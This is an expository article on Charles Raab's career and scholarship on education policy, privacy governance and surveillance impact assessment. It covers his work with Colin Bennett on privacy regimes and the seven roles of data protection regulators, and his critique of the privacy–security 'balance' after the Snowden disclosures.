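# Charles Raab: scholar of government, privacy and surveillance

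## Who is Charles Raab, and how did he come to study privacy?

Charles D. Raab is a political scientist at the University of Edinburgh, where he joined the academic staff in 1964 and is now Professor Emeritus. He studies how governments and companies handle information about people, and who oversees them. His best-known book, *The Governance of Privacy*, written with the political scientist Colin Bennett, treats the protection of personal data as a problem of government as well as of law. This approach is also relevant to artificial intelligence, because many AI systems learn from records about individuals, which data protection law already covered, or help make decisions about them. Raab has been a fellow of the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, and has sat on several ethics panels.

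In *Privacy and Security Inquiry*, his evidence to Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, Raab (2014) said he studied privacy, the processing of personal information, surveillance, and the arrangements that regulate them. He added that he was not a specialist in the intelligence services.

### Privacy, surveillance and those who govern them

Information privacy is the protection of people against misuse of information about them. European law usually calls it data protection. It is narrower than privacy in the everyday sense, which also covers the home, the body and family life. A hospital that passes a patient's diagnosis to her employer breaches her information privacy, even if nobody has intruded on her home. The core rules are fairly simple. Organisations should collect no more data than they need and keep it accurate and secure, and people should be able to see what an organisation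 holds about them. The interviewee in WiredGov's *Trust, technology and slippers with torches* looked through his copy of the UK's Data Protection Act of 1984 and found most of the ideas of present-day law already there.

Surveillance is the systematic collection and use of information about people to manage, influence or protect them. It includes cameras and phone-tapping, as well as the supermarket loyalty cards, website cookies and car navigation systems that William Webster, a colleague of Raab's at Stirling, gave as examples in 2012. Surveillance is not bad by definition, and most people would want some forms of it, such as a register of infectious disease.

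A data protection authority is the public body that supervises how organisations handle personal information. In the UK this is the Information Commissioner. The authority is one part of the governance of privacy, where governance means the steering of an area of social life by the state together with companies, professions, campaigners and technology. For example, a firm that sets its browser to block tracking cookies changes how much privacy people have, and so does a trade association that writes a code of practice for its members. A political scientist will want to know which of these actors has the power to change anything, and Raab asked that question about schools before he asked it about databases.

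### Sixty years at Edinburgh

Raab took a BA at Columbia and an MA at Yale, and Edinburgh recruited him from Yale to his first academic post. The Department of Politics had begun work only the year before, and in 1964–65 it had four academics, according to *Fifty Years and More*, Raab's (2012) history of the department. With so few staff, he taught across the subject, from the history of political thought to African politics and American cities. In the early 1970s he started a course on social science and public policy, which covered the relation between research and policy as both a process and an ethical matter. He believes it was probably the first policy course in any British politics degree.

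He was a lecturer until 1979, a senior lecturer until 1994 and a reader until 1999, when he became Professor of Government. He held that chair until 2007 and again from 2012 to 2015, and was professor emeritus and honorary fellow for the five years in between. His University of Edinburgh staff profile, *Professor Emeritus Charles Raab*, lists him as head of department from 2002 to 2005. In his history he gives the starting date as 2003 in one place and as mid-2002, which fits the profile, in another. The number of academic staff grew during those years from the mid-teens to the low twenties.

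The history is mostly about colleagues and buildings, but it occasionally touches on his own field. He called the thin-walled offices of the Adam Ferguson Building "an eavesdropper's honey pot". In a footnote, he objected that the "right to be forgotten", the idea that people should be able to have old information about themselves removed, was not a right and was probably impossible to put into practice. Events have partly contradicted him. In 2014 the European Court of Justice required search engines to remove some links on request, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, in force since 2018, includes a right to erasure that it also calls the "right to be forgotten". It is still unclear whether information can be removed from the internet entirely.

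Raab held most of his visiting posts during the years he studied privacy. He went to the Tilburg Institute for Law, Technology, and Society in the Netherlands in 1999 and 2007, to the Oxford Internet Institute in 2007, and to Victoria University of Wellington in 2014. In 2006 he was at Queen's University in Ontario, where David Lyon, the sociologist who did most to establish surveillance studies as a field, was based. Hanse-IAS's *Prof. em. Charles D. Raab* lists a fellowship at that German institute for advanced study in May and June 2009, with one project on privacy as a social value and another on privacy commissioners. He published articles with nearly the same titles as these projects in 2012 and 2011, respectively.

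### Who runs the schools?

Much of Raab's research from 1973 to 2000 was on education policy. Its main result was *Governing Education: A Sociology of Policy since 1945* (1988), written with Andrew McPherson, which won the book prize of the Standing Conference on Studies in Education the next year. McPherson and Raab wanted to know who had made education policy in Scotland since the Second World War, and how. They began from a puzzle that the former minister Bruce Millan had put to them. A minister had the formal power to decide, but Millan complained that in practice he could not settle a matter just by making up his mind, because policy meant consultation.

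McPherson and Raab interviewed people who had made the policy, 13 on the record and 12 anonymously. They transcribed the on-the-record interviews in full and agreed a text with each speaker; the transcripts ran from 40 to 320 pages. Jordan (1989), a political scientist at Aberdeen, summarises the main findings in a review, *A Book o' Pairts*. Civil servants could matter more to decisions than party manifestos did. Parliament mattered rather little. One interviewee recalled that opposition MPs had much to contribute only if the teachers' union or a local director of education had briefed them, and that civil servants sometimes supplied both the headings for an opposition speech and the minister's reply to it. The networks that made policy also tended to admit people who already shared certain values, without anyone quite intending it. These people shared, among other things, a picture of the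 good Scottish school as open to the talented child of a small town. McPherson and Raab called this picture a myth because it left out much of the country.

McPherson and Raab also suggested that power might be moving away from the education profession, towards officials who acted as agents of the government of the day. Jordan thought this worth exploring, but he criticised the theory they used. He complained that they tried out "pluralism" (many groups compete to influence government) and "corporatism" (government bargains with a few recognised groups and draws them into running policy), then conceded near the end that neither fitted. He thought the material needed to be analysed in terms of networks. He also had some doubts about the method, since people may be less frank on the record, and a researcher who gets close to policy-makers may come to see the world as they do. The second doubt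 is serious because the book relies chiefly on what insiders remembered. Jordan nonetheless judged the book a serious contribution, and valued the interviews as a source that others could use.

A year before the book came out, Raab (1987) reviewed another answer to the question, Walter Humes's *The Leadership Class in Scottish Education*, a provocative critique of the people in charge. The review's title, *The 'Leadership Class' Dismissed*, left little doubt that he rejected it. He also remarked that people rarely attempted a broad interpretation of a Scottish policy system.

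Much of this carries over into Raab's work on privacy. A statute on personal data, like a minister's formal power over schools, settles less than it seems to, so one has to study the officials, professions and organised interests that put it into effect. Raab used "networks", the word Jordan had found missing, in the titles of two articles on privacy regulators published in 2010 and 2011, though nothing shows that the review prompted this. *Governing Education*, however, reconstructs the past of one small country, where a researcher could hope to interview many of the most influential people. Data protection has no such small group, and Raab's writing on it is comparative and often practical, with proposals for what regulators and organisations should do.

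### From 1982 to the 1990s

The Surveillance Studies Network, a scholarly association, says in its *Outstanding Achievement Award* citation for Raab that he came to surveillance studies in the 1990s, after 25 years of research on education policy. His own list of publications includes earlier work on privacy. In 1982 the Social Research Association published *Data Protection and Privacy*, the proceedings of a conference, which Raab edited and introduced.

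The UK still had no data protection statute at the time. The German state of Hesse had passed an act in 1970, Sweden in 1973 and France in 1978, as González Fuster recounts in *The Emergence of Personal Data Protection as a Fundamental Right* (2014). In July 1982, a Home Office minister told the MP Alf Dubs that the government meant to legislate "as soon as practicable", according to Hansard (1982), the record of parliamentary debates. Dubs thought it intolerable that secret and possibly wrong records could be used against people. In a debate that April, also recorded in Hansard, another speaker had said that no such law would be credible without an independent data protection authority. The speaker also doubted that the Home Office was the right department to draft the law, because it was itself responsible for police intelligence, national security and immigration files. The proceedings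 were part of this argument, and one of the papers, by F. M. Martin, discussed what should follow the Lindop committee, which had advised the government on data protection in 1978.

It is less clear how Raab, an expert on schools, came to edit such a volume, but it was probably through an Edinburgh group on the social responsibility of science, which he had helped to found with the sociologist Frank Bechhofer and others. He and Bechhofer pressed the group to consider the responsibilities of social scientists as well, and by the early 1980s it had become the Scottish branch of the Social Research Association. Social researchers collect personal information, so a data protection law would have affected their work.

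One edited volume is not enough to establish a research programme, and the network's date is defensible if read narrowly. Surveillance studies was hardly a field in 1982. Gary Marx's study of undercover policing appeared in 1988 and Lyon's first book on surveillance in 1994. The claim that Raab studied education first and privacy afterwards is harder to defend, because he dates his education research from 1973 to 2000 and so worked on both for years.

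Raab also joined a project on police co-operation across European borders, led by Malcolm Anderson, who held the department's chair of politics. The resulting book, *Policing the European Union*, came out in 1995. Police forces that co-operate exchange files on people, and Raab recalls that Anderson's subject "intersected with my own research on privacy and personal data". By his account, then, he brought his privacy research to the policing project rather than starting it there. The best reading of all this seems to be that Raab was interested in privacy by 1982 and that it grew into a main line of his research in the 1990s.

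By the middle of that decade he was writing about data protection in electronic government, the use of computer networks to run public services. The Surveillance Studies Network names John Taylor, Christine Bellamy and Perri 6 (whose surname is the numeral) as his collaborators in this period. Electronic government creates a conflict between coordinating services and keeping information confidential. A social worker, a doctor and a housing officer may serve a family better if they can see one another's files, but the family gave each of them information for a particular purpose and may have expected them not to share it. Raab worked on this problem for years. The think tank Demos later published a chapter on information sharing and confidentiality by 6, Bellamy and Raab, and in 2010 an article he wrote with 6 and others applied ideas from risk management to the same dilemma.

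### CRISP and the Scottish Privacy Forum

In 2012 Raab founded the Centre for Research into Information, Surveillance and Privacy (CRISP) with Webster and Kirstie Ball, an expert on employee monitoring. By then, European and Canadian funders were paying for a series of projects on surveillance, and Raab took part in many of them. The centre gave such work a lasting base. The University of Stirling (2012) announced it as the first research centre in Europe to focus on the surveillance society.

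CRISP is a network of universities. According to the University of Stirling's *About CRISP*, it runs a doctoral training school every two years, an annual public lecture, online seminars, and a session at a yearly data protection conference that practitioners attend. Raab is a general editor of its book series with Routledge. CRISP's members have advised the Information Commissioner, the Home Office, the Scottish Government and the United Nations, among others.

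Sources disagree about which universities belong to CRISP. Stirling, Edinburgh and the Open University founded it. Later lists all include Stirling, Edinburgh and St Andrews, where Ball is now a professor, but differ about the rest. Coventry and Essex also appear in the University of Stirling's *CRISP*, the University of Edinburgh's *Centre for Research into Information, Surveillance and Privacy* and the University of St Andrews' *Centre for Research into Information, Surveillance, and Privacy*, dated November 2022. Raab's profile lists Southampton and Manchester Metropolitan instead. The most recent list, in the Surveillance Studies Network's 2026 citation for Ball, consists of St Andrews, Edinburgh, Stirling and Manchester Metropolitan. Those four are the safest answer, with Southampton a possible fifth.

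CRISP also hosts the Scottish Privacy Forum, which Raab helped to found, and runs it jointly with the Information Commissioner's Office. The University of Stirling's *Scottish Privacy Forum* describes a group of about 40 people from central and local government, the health service, universities and private practice, who usually meet twice a year. Recent meetings have covered body-worn police cameras, children's privacy and AI in public services. The network's citation for Raab dates both the forum and CRISP to 2012. But at CRISP's launch that year, Ken Macdonald, the assistant commissioner, recalled that his office had helped to set up the forum in 2009, and he welcomed the new centre as a way to secure its future. Macdonald's account is better evidence because he spoke at the time and for one of the founding bodies.

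Raab is a Fellow of the Academy of Social Sciences and of the Royal Society of Arts. The Surveillance Studies Network, of which he was an early director, gave him its Outstanding Achievement Award in 2024, to be presented at its conference in Ljubljana that May. Marx and Lyon had received it before him. Ball and Webster, who founded CRISP with him, nominated him, so the citation's warm praise comes from close colleagues. They credited him with more than 100 publications and with influence among practitioners and policy-makers as well as academics.

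## How did Raab and Colin Bennett explain the way privacy is protected?

Colin Bennett began teaching political science at the University of Victoria, in Canada, in 1986, according to the biographical note to Bennett's (2008) *Usual Suspects and Strange Bedfellows*. In 1992 he published a comparison of data protection policy in Europe and the United States, and in 1998 he and Raab wrote an article about who bears the risks to privacy. In their book *The Governance of Privacy*, Bennett and Raab (2003) described the means advanced industrial states use to protect personal information, and argued that protection depends on combining them. They also argued that no country can act alone, because what it achieves depends on what other countries do. A second edition followed in 2006. Bennett and Raab (2018), in *Revisiting "The Governance of Privacy"*, tested the book's account against 15 years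 of new technology.

Bennett and Raab began by asking who governs the handling of personal information, and how, a question close to the one McPherson and Raab had asked about Scottish schools. Most people in the field already shared an answer, which Bennett and Raab called the privacy paradigm. This was the largely unquestioned view that privacy is an individual right secured by data-protection principles. Under these principles, a person should know what an organisation does with her data and normally consent to it. She should also be able to see the data, have mistakes corrected, and complain if something goes wrong. Bennett and Raab did not reject the paradigm, but they thought it neglected the relation between privacy and social equality. It also largely leaves out which institutions make the right effective.

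### Four families of instruments

Bennett and Raab sorted the policy instruments, the tools used to carry out a policy, into four families.

Transnational instruments are agreements and rules that apply across borders. The European Union's Data Protection Directive of 1995 was the most influential example. It bound the member states and also affected other countries, because it included a test of whether their laws adequately protected data from Europe. The 1980 guidelines of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Council of Europe's 1981 convention had already set out the basic principles.

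Regulatory instruments are national laws and the authorities that oversee them, such as the UK's Data Protection Act and its Information Commissioner.

Self-regulatory instruments are measures that organisations adopt for themselves. Companies used terms like "privacy policy" and "code of practice" rather loosely, so Bennett and Raab distinguished commitments, codes, standards and seals. They wanted organisations to use all four in turn. An online shop, for example, would publicly promise to protect its customers' data, write the promise into rules for its staff, have a standards body certify those rules, and only then display a privacy seal on its website.

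Individuals can use some technical instruments themselves, such as encryption and tools that block tracking cookies. Governments promote others as a matter of policy, such as public-key infrastructure, which lets people verify each other's identity online. A third kind is built into a system's design. Here Bennett and Raab drew on the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who argued that computer code regulates behaviour much as law does. In the early 2000s, few data protection authorities thought of using technology to enforce the law, and many people suspected that technology was part of the problem rather than a solution.

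### Why a regime and not a toolbox

Bennett and Raab used the term "privacy regime" for the interacting set of instruments and actors that protects privacy in a jurisdiction. The actors include ministers and officials, the regulator, the organisations that hold data, the people the data describe, technology developers, campaigners and the media. Bennett and Raab preferred this term to "toolbox", which writers on public policy often use for a government's instruments. They found the toolbox metaphor rather inappropriate because it suggests that each tool works separately.

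The instruments in a regime can support or hinder one another. A code of practice may help a firm obey the law. But an industry may also offer a code to persuade a government that it needs no law, an argument business interests in North America were still making when the book appeared.

The EU–US Privacy Shield, which Bennett and Raab discussed in 2018, shows how privacy instruments can depend on one another. American companies could choose whether to join this scheme for handling data from Europe, but once a company had promised to follow the rules, the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, could penalise it for breaking that promise. The scheme needed an international agreement, a voluntary commitment and a national regulator, none of which would have achieved much alone. The drawback of thinking in regimes is that it becomes hard to tell which part made the difference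 when they all interact.

### The seven jobs of a regulator

Data protection authorities are central to most privacy regimes, and Bennett and Raab divided the work of these authorities into seven roles. As an ombudsman, an authority takes up complaints from individuals. As an auditor, it checks how organisations handle data, and as a consultant, it advises them, for instance on a new computer system. As an educator, it explains to the public what their rights are, and as a negotiator, it settles the terms of a code with a trade association. It also advises governments on policy, and as an enforcer, it may issue orders or fines.

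The list was meant to make it possible to judge how well an authority did each job. Authorities must divide limited resources between the roles, and some of the roles conflict, because a company may hesitate to ask for advice from an office that can also fine it.

Regulators used the list as the basis for a self-assessment in 2007–08, under a programme called the London Initiative. Giovanni Buttarelli, then the European Data Protection Supervisor, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the GDPR took account of all seven functions, and credited Bennett and Raab with the list, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca. The GDPR divides the work much more finely. In *Data Protection Authorities and Information Technology*, Szekely and Raab (2017) counted 22 tasks and some 26 powers, which they saw as an addition to the older roles. The list may be slightly incomplete because it doesn't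 name policy research, which about half of authorities carry out, according to *Privacy regulators and their many hats*, published by the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP). This research could, however, count as part of advising on policy.

The balance between the roles has changed since 2006. Bennett and Raab reported that authorities were doing more to educate the public and that enforcement had become more prominent. Commissioners in Canada and Australia, who had relied on investigating and resolving complaints, came under pressure to take a harder line with powerful companies. In *GDPR in practice* (2024), the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights called the authorities "the key enforcers" of the right to data protection.

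Authorities also work together. The world's commissioners have met every year since 1979, and Raab (2011), in *Networks for Regulation*, traced how they had tried to form a common outlook and the means to enforce rules across borders. The Global Privacy Enforcement Network followed in 2010 and came to include more than 50 authorities. The Australian legal scholar Graham Greenleaf (2021), in *Global Data Privacy 2021*, found that 105 of 120 national authorities belonged to at least one network. But Bennett and Raab thought in 2018 that the commissioners were only slowly gaining the capacity and legitimacy to shape policy as the OECD does.

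### A race to the top or to the bottom?

Personal data can cross a border in seconds, so a company that dislikes one country's rules may be able to process its data in another. In a "race to the bottom", countries compete for investment in information technology by weakening their rules. Bruen (2006), in a review of *The Governance of Privacy*, compared this with banking, where depositors move their money to secretive jurisdictions. In a "race to the top", countries with strict rules lead others to strengthen theirs. A government may tighten its law so that its firms can keep receiving European data, and a global company may find it simpler to apply the strictest standard everywhere.

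Bennett and Raab subtitled their last chapter "a race to the top, the bottom, or somewhere else?" They concluded that interdependence could lead to the highest standard, to competitive deregulation, or to something more complicated than either. This forecast excludes almost nothing, but they had reasons for caution. One was that evidence for either race often rests on guesses about why a government or company acted as it did.

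More countries have since adopted privacy laws. Bennett and Raab counted about 43 countries with general privacy laws in the mid-2000s, and 120 jurisdictions by the end of 2016. The second figure is based on Greenleaf's criteria, which require a law to cover the country comprehensively, contain a minimum set of principles and provide some official means of enforcement. Greenleaf (2025), in *172 Countries with Data Privacy Laws*, counted 172 by March 2025. Simpson, in the IAPP's *Notes on the updated Global Privacy Law and DPA Directory*, gives a more recent figure of 179 out of 240 jurisdictions, home to about 80% of the world's population. The IAPP counts differently, so this total is not directly comparable with Greenleaf's.

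Europe's influence explains part of this growth. According to the think tank CEPA, countries have copied European rules partly because they share Europe's concerns and partly to keep data flowing. Albania, for example, passed a law in December 2024 that explicitly aligns the country with the EU's GDPR. *The Safeguards of Privacy Federalism* similarly argues that in federations, the states that legislate first tend to raise standards elsewhere rather than lower them.

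This is fairly good evidence of a race to the top in legislation, but much weaker evidence about protection, because a country can pass a strict law and then give its regulator no staff. Bennett and Raab had asked whether more policy necessarily meant more privacy, and they considered the scope and effectiveness of laws more important than their number. Counting new laws is also becoming less informative. In *Global data privacy laws 2025*, Greenleaf (2025) judged for the first time that revisions of existing laws mattered more than new laws, and a revision can loosen or tighten a law.

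### Reviewers and critics

Bennett and Raab have called their book a "landmark". Independent reviewers also praised it. Bruen, who wrote for computer security specialists, found it scholarly but accessible, and recommended it to technical readers because technology alone would not solve the problem. Zimmer (2008), in *Privacy Protection in the Network Society*, called it insightful and recommended it to anyone wanting to understand how Europe and the United States differ. A reviewer in the journal *Public Administration* considered it the most careful analysis available of the actors and tools involved, though the publisher chose that extract. The regulators' use of the seven roles is better evidence that the book affected policy, which good reviews do not show.

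Scholars of surveillance made the more basic objection that privacy is the wrong defence. The media theorist Felix Stalder (2002) argued this in *Privacy is not the antidote to surveillance*, a year before the book came out. He described privacy as a bubble around each person, who decides what may pass through it. He thought this could not work in a society where people leave data behind whenever they use a phone, a bank card or a motorway toll. Nobody has time to make dozens of careful decisions a day about who may collect what. People also do not always want to keep their data to themselves, since a hospital may need the records of a patient who arrives unconscious.

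Stalder's main concern was power. A customer who waits 25 minutes for her bank to answer the phone cannot tell whether the lines are busy or the bank has ranked her as unimportant. He wanted to hold institutions accountable for how they use data, as democracies try to do with governments, instead of marking out a private space for each citizen.

Bennett (2011), writing alone, replied to such critics in *In Defense of Privacy*. He accepted that they had opened up new and broader lines of research, but said they often relied on faulty assumptions about how people now framed and governed the issue. He argued that privacy had proved extraordinarily resilient, both as a concept and as a set of policy instruments, and that surveillance scholars "must learn to live with it". Gilliom (2011), in *A Response to Bennett's 'In Defence of Privacy'*, answered that he wanted to do away with the "regime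 of privacy" and not with privacy itself. Stalder, who also took part in the exchange, now conceded that privacy remained vital as a check on institutions that collect and act on people's data.

Stalder's original argument works well against the privacy paradigm, which expects a good deal of vigilance from individuals, but less well against a privacy regime. An authority that audits and fines companies is an example of the institutional accountability he asked for, and it can protect people who have never read a privacy policy. But Bennett's appeal to resilience does not settle the matter, because a concept can survive for decades while surveillance keeps growing. Stalder's objection has also lasted, and the title of Peacock (2023), *Why privacy is not the antidote we need to intrusive digital surveillance*, nearly repeats his.

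### Second thoughts

In their review of the book, published online in September 2018 and in print in July 2020, Bennett and Raab found that the four families still covered every instrument. The main change was that instruments had spread beyond the countries where they began. Around 2000, few organisations in Europe carried out privacy impact assessments, and codes of practice were common only in a few countries, such as the UK, New Zealand and the Netherlands. The GDPR brought these and other instruments together in a single law.

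The finding of stability calls for a little caution, because Bennett and Raab deliberately kept their old categories to compare the two periods, and categories as broad as "regulatory" and "technical" can absorb almost anything new. They also admitted that regulation had become extraordinarily difficult to separate from self-regulation, since the GDPR encourages codes and seals that companies once offered as alternatives to law. They suggested that privacy governance everywhere might now be "co-regulatory". Regulators advise organisations on which tools to use and are ready to punish them, while organisations collect evidence that they have taken care.

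The most serious omission they found in the book was the courts. In 2014 the European Court of Justice gave its "right to be forgotten" ruling in the Google Spain case. In 2015, after a challenge by the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems, it struck down Safe Harbour, the predecessor of Privacy Shield. Bennett and Raab said they would never have contemplated such rulings when they wrote the book. They had set out to look beyond statutes and case law, which may be why they paid judges so little attention. The Court also struck down Privacy Shield in July 2020, the month the review appeared in print.

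They had underestimated some other things too. The book had only one sentence on the United Nations and barely mentioned the commissioners' collective work. It also appeared before most people in the field understood how hard it is to make data anonymous. Deleting the names from medical records, for example, may not stop someone from working out whose they are.

Bennett and Raab thought the reasons people gave for using the instruments had changed more than the instruments had, and they identified four shifts. The first was towards accountability, which requires an organisation to follow the rules and show that it does. They doubted that the usual measures, such as privacy management programmes, addressed the core of what accountability means. The second was towards ethics, though they could not tell whether this was more than a fashion. The third was towards risk, so that organisations now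 had to estimate the likelihood and severity of harm. The GDPR calls for an objective assessment, which Bennett and Raab considered highly doubtful. Finally, scholars had come to see privacy as valuable to society as well as to individuals, but this idea had influenced lawmakers and regulators less.

These ideas can lead to different policies. A company that thinks in terms of risk may decide that a minor intrusion is not worth the cost of preventing it, but someone who thinks in terms of rights will object to the intrusion even if it does no measurable harm.

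Bennett and Raab used a code of practice to show why the reasons matter. A bank might write a code about which staff may look at customers' accounts. If the purpose is accountability, the code will probably require a log of every search, so that the bank can prove to the regulator who looked at what. If the purpose is to reduce risk, the bank will concentrate on the accounts where misuse would do most damage, perhaps those of customers hiding from a violent partner. A bank that wants its staff to think ethically may keep the rules short and spend its time discussing cases, such as whether to look up a neighbour's account when the system allows it. The three codes might have the same title, and Bennett and Raab's typology would put them all in the same category. Yet a bank could succeed at one of these aims and fail at another, for instance by logging every search but failing to prevent improper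 ones.

Raab and Bennett said much the same about encryption and data protection laws, and conceded that the book had been "insensitive" to such questions of justification. This is a real limitation, because two countries could have similar statutes and regulators and still protect privacy very differently if one legislated to satisfy its trading partners and the other because its citizens were worried about privacy. The count of 172 countries includes laws of both kinds.

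## Why does Raab think surveillance harms more than individuals, and how would he assess it?

Raab had argued for the social value of privacy on his own, years before he and Bennett found lawmakers slow to accept it. In *Privacy, Social Values and the Public Interest*, Raab (2012) reviewed the writing on privacy, social relationships and the public interest to work out what privacy is worth beyond its importance as an individual right. He cites the American political scientist Priscilla Regan, who gave three grounds for the social importance of privacy in *Legislating Privacy*. Privacy has a common value because nearly everybody wants some of it, a public value because democratic politics depends on it, and a collective value because one person can hardly have it unless others do too. If most voters published their ballot papers, for example, an employer could draw conclusions about the few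 who refused.

Raab later put the point more strongly in *Security, Privacy and Oversight*, where he called privacy a "constitutive public good", meaning an essential part of society. Surveillance can therefore harm people who aren't being watched. If the police monitor a reporter's phone, her sources may stop calling, and her readers never learn what the sources knew. This argument partly answers Stalder's image of privacy as a bubble. Bennett and Raab had pointed out in their book that intimacy and anonymity help people engage with one another.

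The argument is mostly conceptual. It explains how surveillance could damage a democracy, but not how much surveillance it would take. A majority that does not mind surveillance might also decide that this public good is not worth having. Raab avoids that conclusion by keeping the individual right to privacy as well. In 2014 he told Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee that the validity of a right should not depend on opinion surveys, which he considered hard to interpret and often severely flawed. He and Bennett had used such surveys in 1998, but to find out whose privacy was most at risk.

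### Who gets what data protection?

Raab and Bennett (1998), in *The Distribution of Privacy Risks*, complained that data protection law treats everyone as the same abstract "data subject". The law sets stricter rules for some kinds of data, such as health or religion, but does not distinguish between kinds of people. Regulators also knew much more about the organisations that used data than about the people the data described. Raab and Bennett compared this with medieval maps, which showed the coasts of Europe fairly accurately and the lands beyond the seas much less so. This makes it hard for a regulator to weigh a bank's interests against those of its customers, because the bank can say what a restriction would cost but nobody knows which customers would suffer without one.

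Raab and Bennett warned against assuming that the poor have the least privacy just because welfare offices collect so much information about them. Richer people had the credit cards, and direct marketers targeted them quite precisely. Raab and Bennett suggested that the market might watch the educated middle classes more closely while the state was more threatening to the poor, but they called this guesswork.

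The best evidence they had came from surveys, and it was mixed. In a 1994 American survey of about 1,000 people, 71% of black respondents were very concerned about threats to privacy, compared with 48% of white respondents. People earning less than $15,000 a year were far more concerned than those earning over $75,000. But in a 1993 survey about health records, people with the most education and income were about as worried on many questions as those with the least. Alan Westin, the privacy scholar who interpreted the results, suggested that the well-off used mental health services more and had more often seen their medical information wrongly disclosed. A Hungarian study found that less educated people were less sensitive about their data, the opposite of the general American pattern.

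These surveys measured worry, and Raab and Bennett accepted that worry might not match exposure. There is also reason for caution because Equifax, a credit-reference company with an obvious interest in the subject, backed the American surveys. The UK regulator's published figures showed that two-thirds of people thought privacy very important in 1994, and that fewer than half had heard of the Data Protection Act even when prompted, but they did not break these answers down by social group.

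Raab and Bennett thought regulators should take people's fears into account even before anyone had measured the danger. They drew on research about risk to argue that expert estimates also contain value judgements, and that officials have to respond to public fears anyway. They still wanted studies of actual exposure, reasoning that some science might be better than none. This seems right, but it gives regulators little guidance. In the article, they do not settle whom to protect first if poor people worry more but richer people's data circulate more widely.

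### The argument against "balance"

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for American intelligence, revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency and its British counterpart, GCHQ. The Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees the British agencies, then asked the public what balance to strike between the individual right to privacy and the collective right to security. Raab answered that the question was "mistaken, rhetorical and imprecise".

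He objected that this wording treats privacy as one person's interest and security as everyone's, so that security nearly always wins. If privacy is also a public good, there is a public interest on both sides. He also found the word "security" unclear. It can mean the safety of a country, a neighbourhood or a social group, and it can refer to the real probability of an attack or to how safe people feel. Privacy may even be a kind of security, since a person who is secure at home also has a protected private space. In December 2013, a review group appointed by President Obama had similarly told the US government to protect national security and personal privacy as two forms of security.

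Raab also criticised the image of a pair of scales, because weighing requires a common unit and nobody has one for privacy and safety. People who speak of balance often don't say whether they mean the method or the result, and the word leaves open who does the weighing and how anyone could challenge it. He proposed that the committee instead ask how to stop security measures from becoming the default when other values are at stake. The agencies would have to show that an operation was necessary, proportionate and effective, and that they had taken its effects on privacy seriously. He recommended two American proposals as models: an official at the centre of government responsible for privacy policy, and an oversight board that could assess new technology and hear complaints from whistleblowers.

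The committee kept its own framing when it reported in March 2015. It considered the agencies' bulk interception of communications a legitimate way to find threats, and it rejected the view that the state should let some terrorist attacks happen to uphold individual privacy. But it also found the law too complicated and wanted a single new Act to replace it. Philip Hammond, then Foreign Secretary, took a similar line on privacy, speaking of a balancing act between "the privacy we desire and the security we need".

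Raab replied that Hammond had described people as individuals when they want privacy and as citizens when they want protection, and that the sentence would sound quite different if the two words were swapped. He complained that the committee had not explained what it meant by security, or considered that privacy might matter to anyone but the individual. He preferred two other British reports of 2015. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank, called the balancing metaphor potentially misleading and made much the same point as Raab about the lack of a metric. David Anderson, the lawyer who reviewed terrorism legislation for the government, used the word "balance", but mostly as part of the legal test of whether an interference with privacy is proportionate.

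Raab's approval of Anderson shows the limits of his objection to weighing. He wants the agencies to apply the proportionality test that courts use, which also compares things that have no common unit, so he cannot consistently object to all weighing. He objects to using a slogan to justify an outcome settled in advance, without reasons that anyone can check. His argument also leaves the committee's hard case in place. If intercepting millions of messages would prevent a bombing, somebody has to decide whether to do it, whatever privacy means. Raab accepts that security may prevail in particular cases, provided that its advocates argue for it each time.

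The sociologist Amitai Etzioni has argued that privacy should often, though not always, give way to the common good. Solove (2011), in *Why Privacy Isn't Merely an Individual Right*, agreed that an individual right should not automatically override social interests, but replied that when one person's privacy is weighed against the common good, the person rarely wins. This supports Raab's view that the outcome depends largely on how the conflict is framed. Raab's argument would be stronger with examples of decisions that came out differently once officials recognised the social value of privacy, but he offers few.

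### From privacy to surveillance

Raab worked with David Wright, managing partner of the London consultancy Trilateral Research & Consulting, on assessing such effects before anyone builds a system. They began from the privacy impact assessment, a study of a project's privacy risks and how to reduce them, done before the project starts. The UK Information Commissioner published Europe's first handbook on these assessments in December 2007, according to Wright (2012).

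Raab and Wright (2012), in *Surveillance*, described how an organisation would screen its plans for weaknesses, consult the people affected and, in an extreme case, abandon the project. They then widened the assessment in four stages, pictured as concentric circles. The innermost circle covers the individual's privacy. The next adds effects on that person's relationships, position and freedoms. The third adds groups and categories of people, and the outermost adds society and the political system. An assessment that reaches the outer circles is a surveillance impact assessment.

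Wright and Raab set out a method in a companion paper the same year. It largely follows the steps of a privacy impact assessment, but covers more issues and involves more people. An organisation first decides whether it needs an assessment, then appoints a team and gives it a budget. The team describes the planned system, traces where its information will go, and identifies everyone it may affect, including people who will never use it. The team then consults these people, analyses the risks and proposes remedies. The organisation should publish the report, submit it to outside review and repeat the work if the system changes.

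Most existing assessments were much narrower than this. Wright and Raab (2014), in *Privacy principles, risks and harms*, argued that these assessments dealt almost entirely with data protection, which is only one of seven types of privacy. The others concern the body, behaviour, communications, location, thoughts and feelings, and association with other people. Wright and Raab took the 11 principles in an international standard on personal data and added nine more, such as a right to travel without being tracked and a right not to pay extra for privacy.

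Wright, Friedewald and Gellert (2015), in *Developing and testing a surveillance impact assessment methodology*, noted that airport body scanners had begun to produce anonymous images, so data protection law no longer applied to them. Passengers still have to let a machine examine their bodies, but an assessment limited to personal data might find no problem.

A police force might, for example, plan to put number-plate cameras on every road into one district and log each car's plate, place and time. A data protection assessment would cover how long the force keeps the records, who can search them, and what happens when a camera misreads a plate. In the second circle, the team would consider whether drivers would stop visiting a clinic or a union office because the journey leaves a record. In the third, it would look at who lives in the district. If most residents belong to one minority, the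 police will record their daily journeys far more often than other people's, and neighbours may start to regard the whole area as suspect. In the outermost circle, the team would consider the effect on public protest if people know that the police can list every car parked near a demonstration.

The team would put these points to residents, motorists and local organisations, then look for alternatives. The force might use fewer cameras, spread them across the city, or delete within a day every plate that matches no wanted vehicle. Quick deletion shows how the two kinds of assessment differ in practice, since it would solve much of the data protection problem but do little for residents who object to the choice of district.

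### Cost, vagueness and enforcement

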